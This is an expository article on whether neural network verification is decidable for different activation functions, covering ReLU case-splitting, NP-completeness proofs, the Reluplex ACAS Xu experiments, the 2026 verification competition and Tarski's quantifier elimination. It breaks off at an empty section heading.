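# Activation functions and whether neural network verification can be decided

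## Networks as formulas, and what it means to decide them

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network has a stated property on every input in a given set, or finding an input on which the property fails. A typical property is robustness, which means that no small change to a given image makes a classifier output a different label. The input set is usually infinite, so testing cannot cover all of it. Verification instead reasons directly about the network as a mathematical function.

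Whether an algorithm can always settle such questions depends partly on the activation function, the fixed one-variable function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum. Such an algorithm exists for polynomials and for activation functions made of straight pieces. For a set of functions that includes sigmoid and tanh, whether one exists is an open question that goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski. For some networks that contain sine, no such algorithm can exist. The proofs of this last result also need a way to multiply quantities of unlimited size, so they do not show that sine alone makes verification undecidable. Whether an algorithm exists can also depend on which inputs are allowed and how much accuracy is demanded.

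### Networks and queries

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) define a layer as a matrix A of weights, a vector b of biases and an activation function f, which together turn an input vector x into f(Ax + b). Usually f acts on each coordinate separately, so each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and its bias, and applies f to the sum. The last layer often omits the activation. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, fit the same definition with many weights equal to 0.

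The weights and biases are rational numbers, because an algorithm needs a finite description of the network and an arbitrary real number has infinitely many digits. The inputs, however, range over all real numbers. This is an idealisation, since deployed networks compute in floating-point arithmetic, with a limited number of digits. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that verification tools often treat these networks as real-valued anyway.

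A verification query asks whether some input in a given set makes a network's output satisfy a given condition. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) define this as the question of whether, given a network N and a property P, there are real vectors x and y such that N(x) = y and P(x, y) holds. The query is satisfiable if such vectors exist and unsatisfiable otherwise. The condition usually describes something bad, so a satisfiable query means a counterexample exists and an unsatisfiable one means the network is safe. The annual competition for verification tools follows the same convention, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A robustness query, for example, asks whether any point in a small box around an image gives another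 label the top score.

Decidability concerns whole families of queries, so *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) defines the verification problem for a set F of activation functions. An instance is any network built from functions in F, together with linear inequalities on its inputs and outputs. The problem asks whether some permitted input gives a permitted output. Wurm also defines a "for all" version, which asks whether every permitted input does. The two versions differ little in decidability, because the "for all" version can be settled by checking, for each output inequality, whether some permitted input violates it.

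Many properties of practical interest, including robustness, fairness towards a protected group and the equivalence of two networks, are negations of existence claims, and the tools handle existence claims. A few properties do not reduce to existence questions in this way. For example, "every possible output value occurs for some input" has the form "for every y there exists an x", which mixes the two quantifiers.

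### From a query to a formula

A very small network is enough to show how the translation works. Let

T(x) = f(2x − 1) + f(1 − 2x), for x between 0 and 1,

and ask: can the output exceed 1? The network has one input and two hidden neurons, with weights 2 and −2 and biases −1 and 1. The output adds the two results. The activation function f is still open.

To turn the query into a formula, name every quantity in the computation and write down how the quantities depend on each other:

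- **Variables:** x for the input, z₁ and z₂ for the weighted sums of the hidden neurons, a₁ and a₂ for their outputs, and y for the output of the network.
- **Input condition:** 0 ≤ x and x ≤ 1.
- **One linear equation per weighted sum:** z₁ = 2x − 1, z₂ = 1 − 2x, y = a₁ + a₂.
- **One equation per activation:** a₁ = f(z₁), a₂ = f(z₂).
- **Output condition:** y > 1.

If we join these lines with "and" and put "there exist real numbers x, z₁, z₂, a₁, a₂, y such that" in front, we get an existential sentence, a statement that some real numbers satisfy given equations and inequalities. Once x has a value, the equations determine all the other variables, so the sentence is true exactly when the query is satisfiable. Deeper networks need only more variables and more lines. Bollig gives the construction layer by layer for ReLU networks and shows that the formula's size is polynomial in the size of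 the network.

What the activation lines look like depends on f:

- ReLU, the function max(0, z): either z ≤ 0 and a = 0, or z > 0 and a = z.
- The square: a = z · z.
- Sigmoid, the function eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ): a · (1 + eᶻ) = eᶻ.
- Sine: a = sin z.

The weights in the linear equations are known numbers, so each product in a weighted sum multiplies a variable by a constant, never by another variable. All arithmetic between neurons is therefore linear, and anything beyond linear arithmetic has to come from the activation function. If every neuron applies the identity function, the query is a linear program, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. ReLU adds only a choice between two linear cases. The square adds multiplication of variables, and sigmoid adds the exponential. The choice of f therefore determines the language of the formula, and whether a decision algorithm exists depends on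 that language.

Some layers, such as the attention layers of transformers, multiply computed values by each other, which also adds products to the formula, whatever the activation function is. The query can add products too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes VNN-LIB, the field's common query language, as a fragment of linear arithmetic, but the grammar that Roy and colleagues give for version 2.0 permits the product of two terms. Below, conditions on inputs and outputs are linear unless stated otherwise.

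A language can also express functions it has no symbol for. A function f is definable in a language if some formula of that language holds for exactly those pairs (x, y) where y = f(x). ReLU is definable from linear inequalities, as its activation line shows, so any language that contains linear arithmetic can also describe ReLU neurons. Since x · y = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, a formula with linear equations and a squaring function can express the product of any two variables. Much of the work on other activation functions consists of finding out what they make definable, and the decisive cases are general multiplication and the set of whole numbers.

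### Decidable, semi-decidable, undecidable

A family of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some algorithm halts with the right answer on every one of them, however long it takes, and undecidable otherwise. The standard undecidable example, as Poonen (2012) recounts in *Undecidable Problems*, is the halting problem of determining whether a given computer program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly in all cases.

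The halting problem is nevertheless semi-decidable, which means that some algorithm halts on every yes-instance but may run forever on a no-instance. The algorithm runs the given program and waits for it to halt. Many verification queries allow a similar search. To find out whether T can exceed 1, an algorithm can go through the rational numbers between 0 and 1, compute T at each to more and more decimal places, and stop once some value is certainly above 1. If T exceeds 1 anywhere, continuity ensures that it does so at a rational point, which the search will find. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) proves a general result of this kind for existential sentences that use only strict inequalities and functions that a program can compute to any required accuracy, such as ReLU, sigmoid and sine. The strictness matters because a finite number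 of decimal places can confirm that a value lies above 1 but not that it equals 1.

If the output never exceeds 1, the search never ends. The problem may still be decidable by another method. For ReLU networks, one such method splits the query into finitely many linear programs.

A decidable problem can still be slow to solve. Verification of ReLU networks is decidable but NP-complete, so every known algorithm needs exponential time on the worst instances. In the 2026 competition, the proposer of each benchmark set a time limit for each query, and a tool that ran out of time scored 0 points. Such a timeout depends on the tool, the hardware and the limit, and is not evidence that no algorithm can exist. Success on particular queries also doesn't prove that a whole family of queries is decidable. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, accepts networks with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and trigonometric functions,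 and it can settle individual queries in families for which no known algorithm always works.

Undecidability applies to families of questions, so it does not mean that some particular network is beyond analysis. Poonen observes that a single yes-or-no question can never be undecidable in this sense, because one of two trivial programs, "print yes" and "print no", answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. A single statement can, however, be independent of a given system of axioms, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute it. Suppose that a family is undecidable, a program can list the axioms, another program can translate each question into a statement, and the axioms prove no false answers. Then infinitely many of the statements are independent of the axioms. If only finitely many were, a program could answer every question by using a finite table for those exceptions and,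 for the rest, listing all proofs until it found a proof of the statement or its negation.

If the answer to a query such as "can the output exceed 1?" is yes, a finite calculation at some rational input proves it. So in an undecidable family of such queries, every query independent of the chosen axioms concerns a safe network whose safety those axioms cannot prove. A stronger system of axioms may prove some of these networks safe, but the same argument applies to that system.

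### Four answers for one small network

For the network T, a line or two of algebra settles the query under each of the four activation functions.

| Activation f | T(x) for x between 0 and 1 | Can the output exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | \|2x − 1\|, with maximum exactly 1 | No |
| Square | 2(2x − 1)², which is 2 at x = 0 | Yes |
| Sigmoid | constantly 1 | No |
| Sine | constantly 0 | No |

The sigmoid row follows from the identity σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, where σ is the sigmoid, and the sine row from sin(−z) = −sin z. Both depend on the symmetry of T. A general algorithm could not rely on symmetry, because it would have to handle every network with the same activation function, including those whose weights encode hard problems. The ReLU version of T can itself help encode such problems. It equals 1 only at x = 0 and x = 1, and Bollig uses a rescaled copy of it to force a real-valued input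 to behave like a true-or-false variable, a step in the proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard.

### What can change a verdict

The activation function does not settle decidability alone. Four features of the question matter as well.

When x is between 0 and 1, the sine neurons of T receive arguments between −1 and 1, where sine has only one zero. Over the whole real line, sine has infinitely many evenly spaced zeros, and the undecidability proofs that build on Daniel Richardson's work use them to represent the whole numbers. A wider input range can also change the answer to an individual query. For example, T(2) = 3 with ReLU.

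Allowing a small error can change the answer. The ReLU and sigmoid versions of T reach 1 without exceeding it, but if the question allows an error of 0.01, so that any output above 0.99 counts, both answers become yes. Ladner and colleagues describe the same effect in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. Under the 2026 rules, such near misses therefore no longer count as proof that a property fails. A tolerance also makes the general problem easier. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that a version with a built-in margin of error is NP-complete, and hence decidable, for sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions.

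Verification is the search for an input to a network whose weights are fixed, while training is the problem of deciding whether suitable weights exist for fixed data. In a two-layer network, an unknown weight in the second layer multiplies the output of a neuron that itself depends on unknown weights, so the training formula contains products of variables even if the activation function is the identity. Verification with the identity is a linear program, but training with it is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, according to the survey *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024). Hankala and colleagues prove that the training problem is undecidable when sine is available as an activation function.

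A controller in a vehicle runs over and over, and each output affects the next input. The ReLU version of T maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself, so one can feed its output back in. Its graph has two straight pieces after one pass, four after two and 2ᵏ after k. The translation still works for a fixed number of passes, with a fresh copy of the variables for each pass. But if we ask whether the output ever enters the bad region, there is no limit on the number of copies, so the translation no longer yields a single finite formula. Bournez and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer, verifying a single pass is NP-complete, while the question about unlimited passes is undecidable.

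## Piecewise-linear networks: splitting into linear programs

A ReLU neuron with weighted sum z and output a is in one of two states. It is off if z ≤ 0 and a = 0, and on if z ≥ 0 and a = z. (At z = 0 both descriptions hold and give the same output, so the overlap is harmless.) In either state the neuron obeys only linear equations and inequalities. Choosing a state for every neuron therefore turns the whole query into a linear program, and a network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2ⁿ such choices. This gives a decision procedure:

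1. List all 2ⁿ patterns of on and off.
2. For each pattern, write down the input conditions, the equations for the weighted sums, the equation and inequality for each neuron's state, and the output conditions.
3. Solve each of these linear programs exactly.
4. Answer "satisfiable" if at least one of them has a solution, and "unsatisfiable" otherwise.

This procedure always gives the right answer. Any input that satisfies the query puts each neuron into some state, so it solves the linear program for that pattern of states. Conversely, a solution to any of the programs satisfies every ReLU equation, so its input values satisfy the query. The procedure always halts because there are finitely many patterns and standard methods solve each program in finitely many steps.

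The same idea works for any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces with rational slopes and endpoints. With k pieces per neuron, there are at most kⁿ linear programs. The idea also covers max pooling, which is common in image networks and outputs the largest of several values, because max(u, v) = v + ReLU(u − v).

### The small network, solved exactly

The network T(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x) has two neurons and therefore four activation patterns. The query is whether the output y exceeds 1 for some x between 0 and 1.

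| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Inputs with this pattern | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x = 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 2x − 1 | 1, at x = 1 |
| off | on | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/2 | 1 − 2x | 1, at x = 0 |
| off | off | x = 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The largest output of T is exactly 1, so no input gives y > 1. Linear programs normally allow only "≤", "≥" and "=", so we replace the strict condition y > 1 with y ≥ 1 + t, add t ≤ 1, and maximise t. The pattern contains a counterexample exactly when the largest t is above 0. For T, the largest t over all four patterns is 0.

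A solver can confirm that this value is exactly 0 by using exact arithmetic. If a linear program with rational data has a largest value, some rational point attains it. The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, finds such a point by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing the given numbers, so a computer can store every intermediate result as a fraction and compare the final one with 0 without rounding. A solver that rounds might instead compute the largest output as 1.0000000000000002 and report a counterexample that does not exist.

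### Linear formulas with quantifiers

The procedure needs only linear arithmetic. Tarski's theorem is much stronger because it also covers products of variables. Linear arithmetic cannot express x · x = 2, for example, and every satisfiable linear query has a rational solution.

Within linear arithmetic, formulas that mix "for all" and "there exists" are decidable too. A method called Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes the quantified variables one at a time. Take the statement that there exists an x with

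y ≤ 2x,
x ≤ 3 − y.

The upper line gives the lower bound x ≥ y/2, and the lower line gives the upper bound x ≤ 3 − y. A suitable x exists exactly when the lower bound does not exceed the upper one. This means y/2 ≤ 3 − y, which simplifies to y ≤ 2, a condition that no longer contains x. So "for every y there exists such an x" is false, since y = 3 is a counterexample, but "for every y between 0 and 1 there exists such an x" is true.

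When there are more inequalities, the method pairs every lower bound on x with every upper bound. It handles the parts of an "or" separately and rewrites "for all" as "there is no counterexample". Once all variables are eliminated, only comparisons between known numbers remain, such as 0 ≤ 3.

This settles properties that a single existence query cannot express, such as "every number between 0 and 1 is an output of T". When neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off, y = 2x − 1, so x = (y + 1)/2, and the bounds 1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1 become 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, so the property holds. But the method is slow. If half of k inequalities are lower bounds on a variable and half are upper bounds, removing that variable can leave k²/4 inequalities, and the growth repeats with the next variable.

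Bollig proves the same decidability result differently, by encoding real numbers as infinite strings of digits. For each formula, an algorithm builds a finite automaton that accepts exactly the strings that encode solutions, then checks whether the automaton accepts any string. Both proofs cover every property of a fixed ReLU network that is expressible in linear arithmetic, such as whether two different inputs ever give the same output. They don't cover networks that run in a loop without a limit, for which some questions are undecidable.

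### Why the problem is NP-complete

The number of patterns doubles with each neuron, so a method that avoids listing them all would be useful. Complexity theory gives a partial answer to whether one exists. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every yes-instance has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if, in addition, every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time.

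Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They used the satisfying input itself as the certificate for a satisfiable query, since a program can check it by running it through the network. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out a gap in this argument. The inputs are real numbers, and the argument doesn't limit how many digits it takes to write one down.

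The on/off pattern can serve as a certificate because it takes only n bits and can be checked in polynomial time by solving one linear program. Wurm uses the same kind of certificate for all piecewise-linear activation functions. It records the linear piece on which each neuron operates.

The input can serve as a certificate if a short one always exists. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of Sälzer and Lange's article, proves that one does. The length can be bounded because a corner of a region described by linear inequalities solves a system of linear equations, so its coordinates are quotients of determinants whose length is polynomial in the size of the system.

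To show that the problem is NP-hard, Katz and colleagues translate 3-SAT into it. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

If at least one part of the clause is true, the sum a + b + (1 − c) is at least 1, so the ReLU neuron outputs 0 and the whole expression equals 1. If all three parts are false, the sum and the whole expression are both 0. The network adds the values of all m clauses, and the query is whether this total can equal m.

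The translation works if every input is exactly 0 or 1, but linear input conditions also allow everything in between. Katz and colleagues therefore add, for each input x, an output

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε),

where ε is a very small number, and require this output to lie between 0 and ε. They intend this to keep x within ε of 0 or 1. As printed, the condition fails to do so, because at x = 1/2 both terms are 0, which the condition permits. With every input at 1/2, each clause has the value 1, so the query would be satisfiable for every formula, including those that no choice of true and false satisfies.

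To repair the construction, one can instead require T(x) = 1 for each input x, using the ReLU version of T. This forces x to be exactly 0 or 1, much as in Bollig's proof.

Sälzer and Lange, who repaired the NP-completeness proof, also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with just one layer and simple conditions on inputs and outputs, and for networks whose weights and biases meet only minimal requirements. The expanded version of their paper shows that the problem is still NP-hard when networks have only ReLU neurons and none that apply the identity.

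Deep networks can be hard to verify even with a single input. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each neuron switches state at most once as the input increases, so n neurons create at most n + 1 intervals to check. Depth removes this limit because later layers can fold the interval repeatedly. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether the output can be 0 is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer. In its construction, the output reaches 0 if the encoded formula is satisfiable and otherwise stays at 1/2 or above. The difficulty therefore does not come only from borderline cases like the maximum of T, where the answer depends on an exact equality.

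Random changes to a network do not remove the difficulty either, as *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues.

### What the hardness does and does not imply

Because ReLU verification is NP-complete, it has a polynomial-time algorithm if and only if P = NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists expect that P ≠ NP, but nobody had proved it by late November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability of P ≠ NP at 96% on 24 November. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, still described a solution as a future possibility on 28 November.

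A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out a method that is fast on every network. There could still be a method that is fast on the networks people train, and even the worst networks might need far fewer than 2ⁿ steps.

For that stronger conclusion, researchers used to rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that for some constant c above 1, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least cⁿ steps in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than cⁿ for every c above 1. An internal Claude model found the algorithm in October 2026, and it is accompanied by a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. OpenAI announced a similar result at the same time.

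These algorithms do not make verification fast. Translating a network into 3-SAT may require many more variables than the network has neurons, so the saving may not carry over. The saving also begins only at enormous sizes. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer can store an input that large.

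A network that violates a property always has a short certificate of the violation, namely a counterexample, but no such guarantee is known for safe networks. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* shows that it is coNP-complete to decide whether the output of a width-4 ReLU network stays between −1/8 and 1/8 for all inputs from 0 to 1. coNP is the class of problems whose no-instances have short certificates. If every safe network had a short certificate of safety, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

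### How solvers avoid most of the splits

Many patterns are impossible or irrelevant, and practical solvers save time by excluding them in large groups. The small network T illustrates how.

Suppose first that the query allows only inputs between 0.6 and 1. The weighted sum 2x − 1 then lies between 0.2 and 1, so neuron 1 is on for every permitted input. The other sum, 1 − 2x, lies between −1 and −0.2, so neuron 2 is off. Because these bounds fix both states, one linear program is enough.

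When x is between 0 and 1, both sums range from −1 to 1, so these bounds don't determine whether either neuron is on or off. Splitting on neuron 1 also determines the state of neuron 2. If neuron 1 is on, x is at least 1/2, so the sum of neuron 2 is at most 0 and neuron 2 is off. If neuron 1 is off, neuron 2 is on by the same reasoning. This leaves two linear programs instead of four.

Better bounds make even this split unnecessary. For sums z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins its two endpoints. Inserting the two weighted sums gives

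ReLU(2x − 1) ≤ x and ReLU(1 − 2x) ≤ 1 − x,

and adding these inequalities gives T(x) ≤ 1. The query is unsatisfiable, and no case distinction was necessary. Bounding each neuron separately by a constant would have given only T(x) ≤ 2, because that loses the information that the two neurons cannot both be large for the same x.

Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, builds the search into the simplex method. It represents each ReLU neuron by two variables, one for the weighted sum and one for the output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the weighted sum. The algorithm then repairs one violated equation or bound at a time, which may break others. It splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. In a small example with two ReLU neurons, Reluplex finds a solution without splitting.

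Reluplex also tightens the bounds on its variables as it runs, and fixes a neuron's state whenever the bounds determine it. Katz and colleagues often observed that after splits on about 10% of the neurons, tighter bounds had fixed all the others. If a contradiction follows from an early split, the algorithm can undo all the later ones at once instead of backtracking through them one by one.

Many later solvers use branch and bound. They compute bounds on the output over the whole input set and stop if these prove the property. If not, they split on a neuron or divide the input set, compute tighter bounds for each part, and drop every part where the bounds prove the property. In the worst case, the process fixes every neuron to one of its linear pieces, and each remaining part is a linear program.

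α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, computes linear bounds of the kind used above for T and passes them through the network layer by layer on graphics processors. Several different lines can bound the same neuron, and the solver adjusts their slopes by gradient ascent until the final bound is as tight as it can make it. It also feeds the state chosen in each split back into the bounds. Another solver, NeuralSAT, borrows a technique from programs for Boolean formulas. When a combination of neuron states leads to a contradiction, it records the conflict so that it need not explore the same combination again.

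### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a system then in development that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. An earlier design stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 neural networks, which takes up less than 3 megabytes, replaced the table.

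Each network has five inputs, which describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs, which score the possible advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can keep its course, and the other four are weak or strong turns to the left or right. The six hidden layers contain 300 ReLU neurons in total, so a full list of patterns would have 2³⁰⁰ entries, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

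Katz and colleagues first compared solvers on eight simple satisfiable queries, with a limit of four hours for each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The linear programming solver Gurobi solved three, and four general-purpose logic solvers solved at most two each. Katz and colleagues then checked ten safety properties, some of them on many of the networks. The table shows four of these properties, with times and splits totaled over all networks that Reluplex settled.

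| Property | Outcome | Time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold | proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (one of two such properties) | proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 timeout | – | – |
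| With large vertical separation after a "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | counterexample in 1 network | 11.1 hours | 116,697 |

The counterexample was an input for which the network gave a different answer from the original table, a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations. Across all ten properties, the average depth of nested splits never exceeded 69, far below the 300 neurons. This is why the search could finish, although some single networks still took many hours.

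These results fall short of the exact procedure because Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic. Exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues checked the accumulated rounding error regularly and restored the original equations when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

### The 2026 competition

The ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each, are still used as a benchmark. The 2026 competition included 186 queries about them, with time limits that totaled 6 hours, or just under two minutes per query on average. It also included 18 queries about a much larger network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

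The competition has also grown. It had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). For 2026, Ladner and colleagues count 11 teams, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 queries. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so guessing would lose points on average.

| Place in 2026 | Tool | Main method |
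|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with branch and bound |
| 2 | Vibecheck | a mixture of bounds, exact optimisation and branch and bound |
| 3 | PyRAT | geometric enclosures of the possible values, with branch and bound |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | learning from conflicts, combined with bounds |
| 9 | SuperSimple | a search for counterexamples, then linear bounds without splits |

Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline that stops if its bounds are too loose, still finished ahead of four of the 13 tools. The ranking is only a rough guide to performance on ReLU networks, because it gives every benchmark equal weight, including those with sigmoid or trigonometric functions, and some tools entered only part of the competition. For example, the ReLU specialist nnenum entered 12 benchmarks and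 finished eleventh.

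## Polynomial activations and Tarski's decision method

Verification with polynomial activation functions is decidable because of a theorem about the real numbers that Alfred Tarski proved in 1930 and Abraham Seidenberg later found independently. Tarski's book on the method appeared in 1951. Splitting the problem into linear programs does not work for these functions, since a network whose neurons square their weighted sums has no linear pieces. An algorithm can't rely on rational solutions either. For example, if a single square neuron receives the input x, its output can equal 2, but only when x is √2 or −√2, which are both irrational.

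As far as decidability is concerned, the square represents all non-linear polynomials, because each of them can produce it. For any polynomial p, the difference p(x + 1) − p(x) has a degree one lower than p. Repeated differences therefore lead down to a quadratic, and subtracting its linear part leaves a multiple of x². With the cube, for example, one step is enough:

x² = ((x + 1)³ − x³ − 3x − 1)/3.

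Two cube neurons and a linear term thus do the work of one square neuron, and squares give the product of any two variables.

### Removing quantifiers

Tarski's theorem covers formulas made from real variables, the constants 0 and 1, addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons such as "=" and "<", the words "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". *Intersection graphs of segments and ∃ℝ* (Matoušek, 2014) gives a version in which an algorithm turns every such formula into an equivalent one without quantifiers, a process called quantifier elimination. Fourier–Motzkin elimination does the same for linear arithmetic.

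Take the formula "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0". Completing the square turns the equation into

(x + b/2)² = (b² − 4c)/4.

The left side can take any non-negative value but no negative one, so a suitable x exists exactly when b² − 4c ≥ 0. This condition no longer contains x.

Elimination also handles formulas that mix quantifiers. "For every b there is an x with x² + bx + 1 = 0" becomes "for every b, b² − 4 ≥ 0", which is false at b = 0. If we replace the 1 with −1, the condition becomes b² + 4 ≥ 0, which always holds. A sentence has a quantifier for every variable, so eliminating them all leaves only comparisons between known numbers, as in linear arithmetic. This makes every sentence in the language decidable, including every verification query about a network with polynomial activations.

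The same theorem also covers networks that mix ReLU and square neurons, because ReLU is definable in the language. It allows quadratic conditions on the input and layers that multiply computed values. Robustness often involves a quadratic condition, because the points within a given Euclidean distance of an image form a ball rather than a box.

### Sign tables

Completing the square works only for quadratics. Matoušek describes a general algorithm, due to Muchnik, that uses only the signs of polynomials and never solves an equation. The signs are enough because they determine whether a formula such as "p > 0 and q = 0" is true. As x moves along the real line, the polynomials in a formula change sign only at their roots, and there are finitely many of these. The algorithm lists the resulting sign patterns from left to right in a table.

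For polynomials in one variable x, it works as follows:

1. Add to the list the derivative of every polynomial and the remainder of every division of one polynomial by another of the same or lower degree. Repeat until nothing new appears. The process ends because both operations lower the degree, as *Generalized Taylor formulae, computations in real closed valued fields and quantifier elimination* (2022) explains for the similar Cohen–Hörmander algorithm.
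2. Sort the polynomials by degree and enter them into the table one at a time, starting with the constants.
3. For each new polynomial p, find its sign at every root already in the table. Suppose α is a root of an earlier polynomial q. Dividing p by q gives p = s · q + r, and since q(α) = 0, p(α) equals r(α). The remainder r has a lower degree, so its sign at α is already in the table.
4. Find the new roots of p. If p has opposite signs at the two ends of a gap between neighbouring roots, it has exactly one root in that gap, and otherwise it has none. There cannot be more, because the table already contains every root of the derivative of p, so p either rises or falls throughout the gap. In the two outer gaps, the leading term of p determines its sign far to the left and right.
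5. When the table is complete, answer "true" if the signs in at least one column satisfy the formula.

### The square version of T

With f(z) = z², the network T computes (2x − 1)² + (1 − 2x)² = 8x² − 8x + 2. The query is whether this can exceed 1 for some x between 0 and 1. Substituting the network's equations leaves

there is an x with x ≥ 0, x − 1 ≤ 0 and q(x) > 0, where q(x) = 8x² − 8x + 1.

The derivative of q is 16x − 8. Dividing the linear polynomials x, x − 1 and 16x − 8 by one another gives remainders that put their roots in the order 0, 1/2, 1. For instance, dividing 16x − 8 by x leaves −8, so the derivative is negative at 0. Dividing q by x, by 16x − 8 and by x − 1 leaves 1, −1 and 1, so q is positive at 0, negative at 1/2 and positive at 1. It therefore has one root r between 0 and 1/2 and one root s between 1/2 and 1. The leading term makes q positive far to the left and right,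 so there are no other roots.

| | x < 0 | 0 | 0 to r | r | r to 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 to s | s | s to 1 | 1 | x > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | − | 0 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| x − 1 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | 0 | + |
| 16x − 8 | − | − | − | − | − | 0 | + | + | + | + | + |
| q | + | + | + | 0 | − | − | − | 0 | + | + | + |

Four columns satisfy the query, so the answer is yes: the point 0, the interval from 0 to r, the interval from s to 1, and the point 1. The roots r and s are the irrational numbers (2 − √2)/4 and (2 + √2)/4, but the algorithm does not need their values.

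The method also handles borderline cases exactly. Testing whether T can exceed 2 means replacing q with 8x² − 8x. The remainders at 0, 1/2 and 1 are 0, −2 and 0, so the new polynomial is 0 at both ends and negative everywhere between them. Therefore T cannot exceed 2.

### More than one variable

When a formula has several variables, the algorithm removes them one at a time. To remove x, it treats the polynomials as polynomials in x whose coefficients depend on the other variables. Addition, multiplication and division still work, but the sign of an expression in the other variables may depend on their values. When the algorithm needs such a sign, it follows separate branches for positive, zero and negative. Each branch ends with a complete sign table for x, which shows whether the formula is true or false. The quantifier-free formula lists the conditions along each branch that ends in "true"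 and joins these lists with "or".

Dividing x² + bx + c by its derivative, 2x + b, leaves the remainder c − b²/4, which is the value of the polynomial at its lowest point, x = −b/2.

| Sign of c − b²/4 | Signs of x² + bx + c from left to right | Is there a root? |
|---|---|---|
| positive | + | no |
| zero | + 0 + | yes |
| negative | + 0 − 0 + | yes |

The "yes" branches together give c − b²/4 ≤ 0, which is equivalent to the earlier condition b² − 4c ≥ 0. If the leading coefficient is also a variable a, the algorithm must first branch on its sign, because the polynomial is not quadratic when a = 0. A root then exists if a ≠ 0 and b² − 4ac ≥ 0, if a = 0 and b ≠ 0, or if all three coefficients are 0.

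Branching also settles network properties that mix quantifiers, such as "every number y between 0 and 2 is an output of the square version of T". The polynomial 8x² − 8x + 2 − y equals 2 − y at x = 0 and x = 1, and −y at x = 1/2. It has a root between 0 and 1 exactly when 0 ≤ y ≤ 2, so the property holds.

The algorithm handles "for all" the same way Fourier–Motzkin elimination does. *A First Complete Algorithm for Real Quantifier Elimination in Isabelle/HOL* (2022) contains a version with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and Cohen and Mahboubi had earlier formalised Tarski's own algorithm in the proof assistant Coq.

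### What it costs

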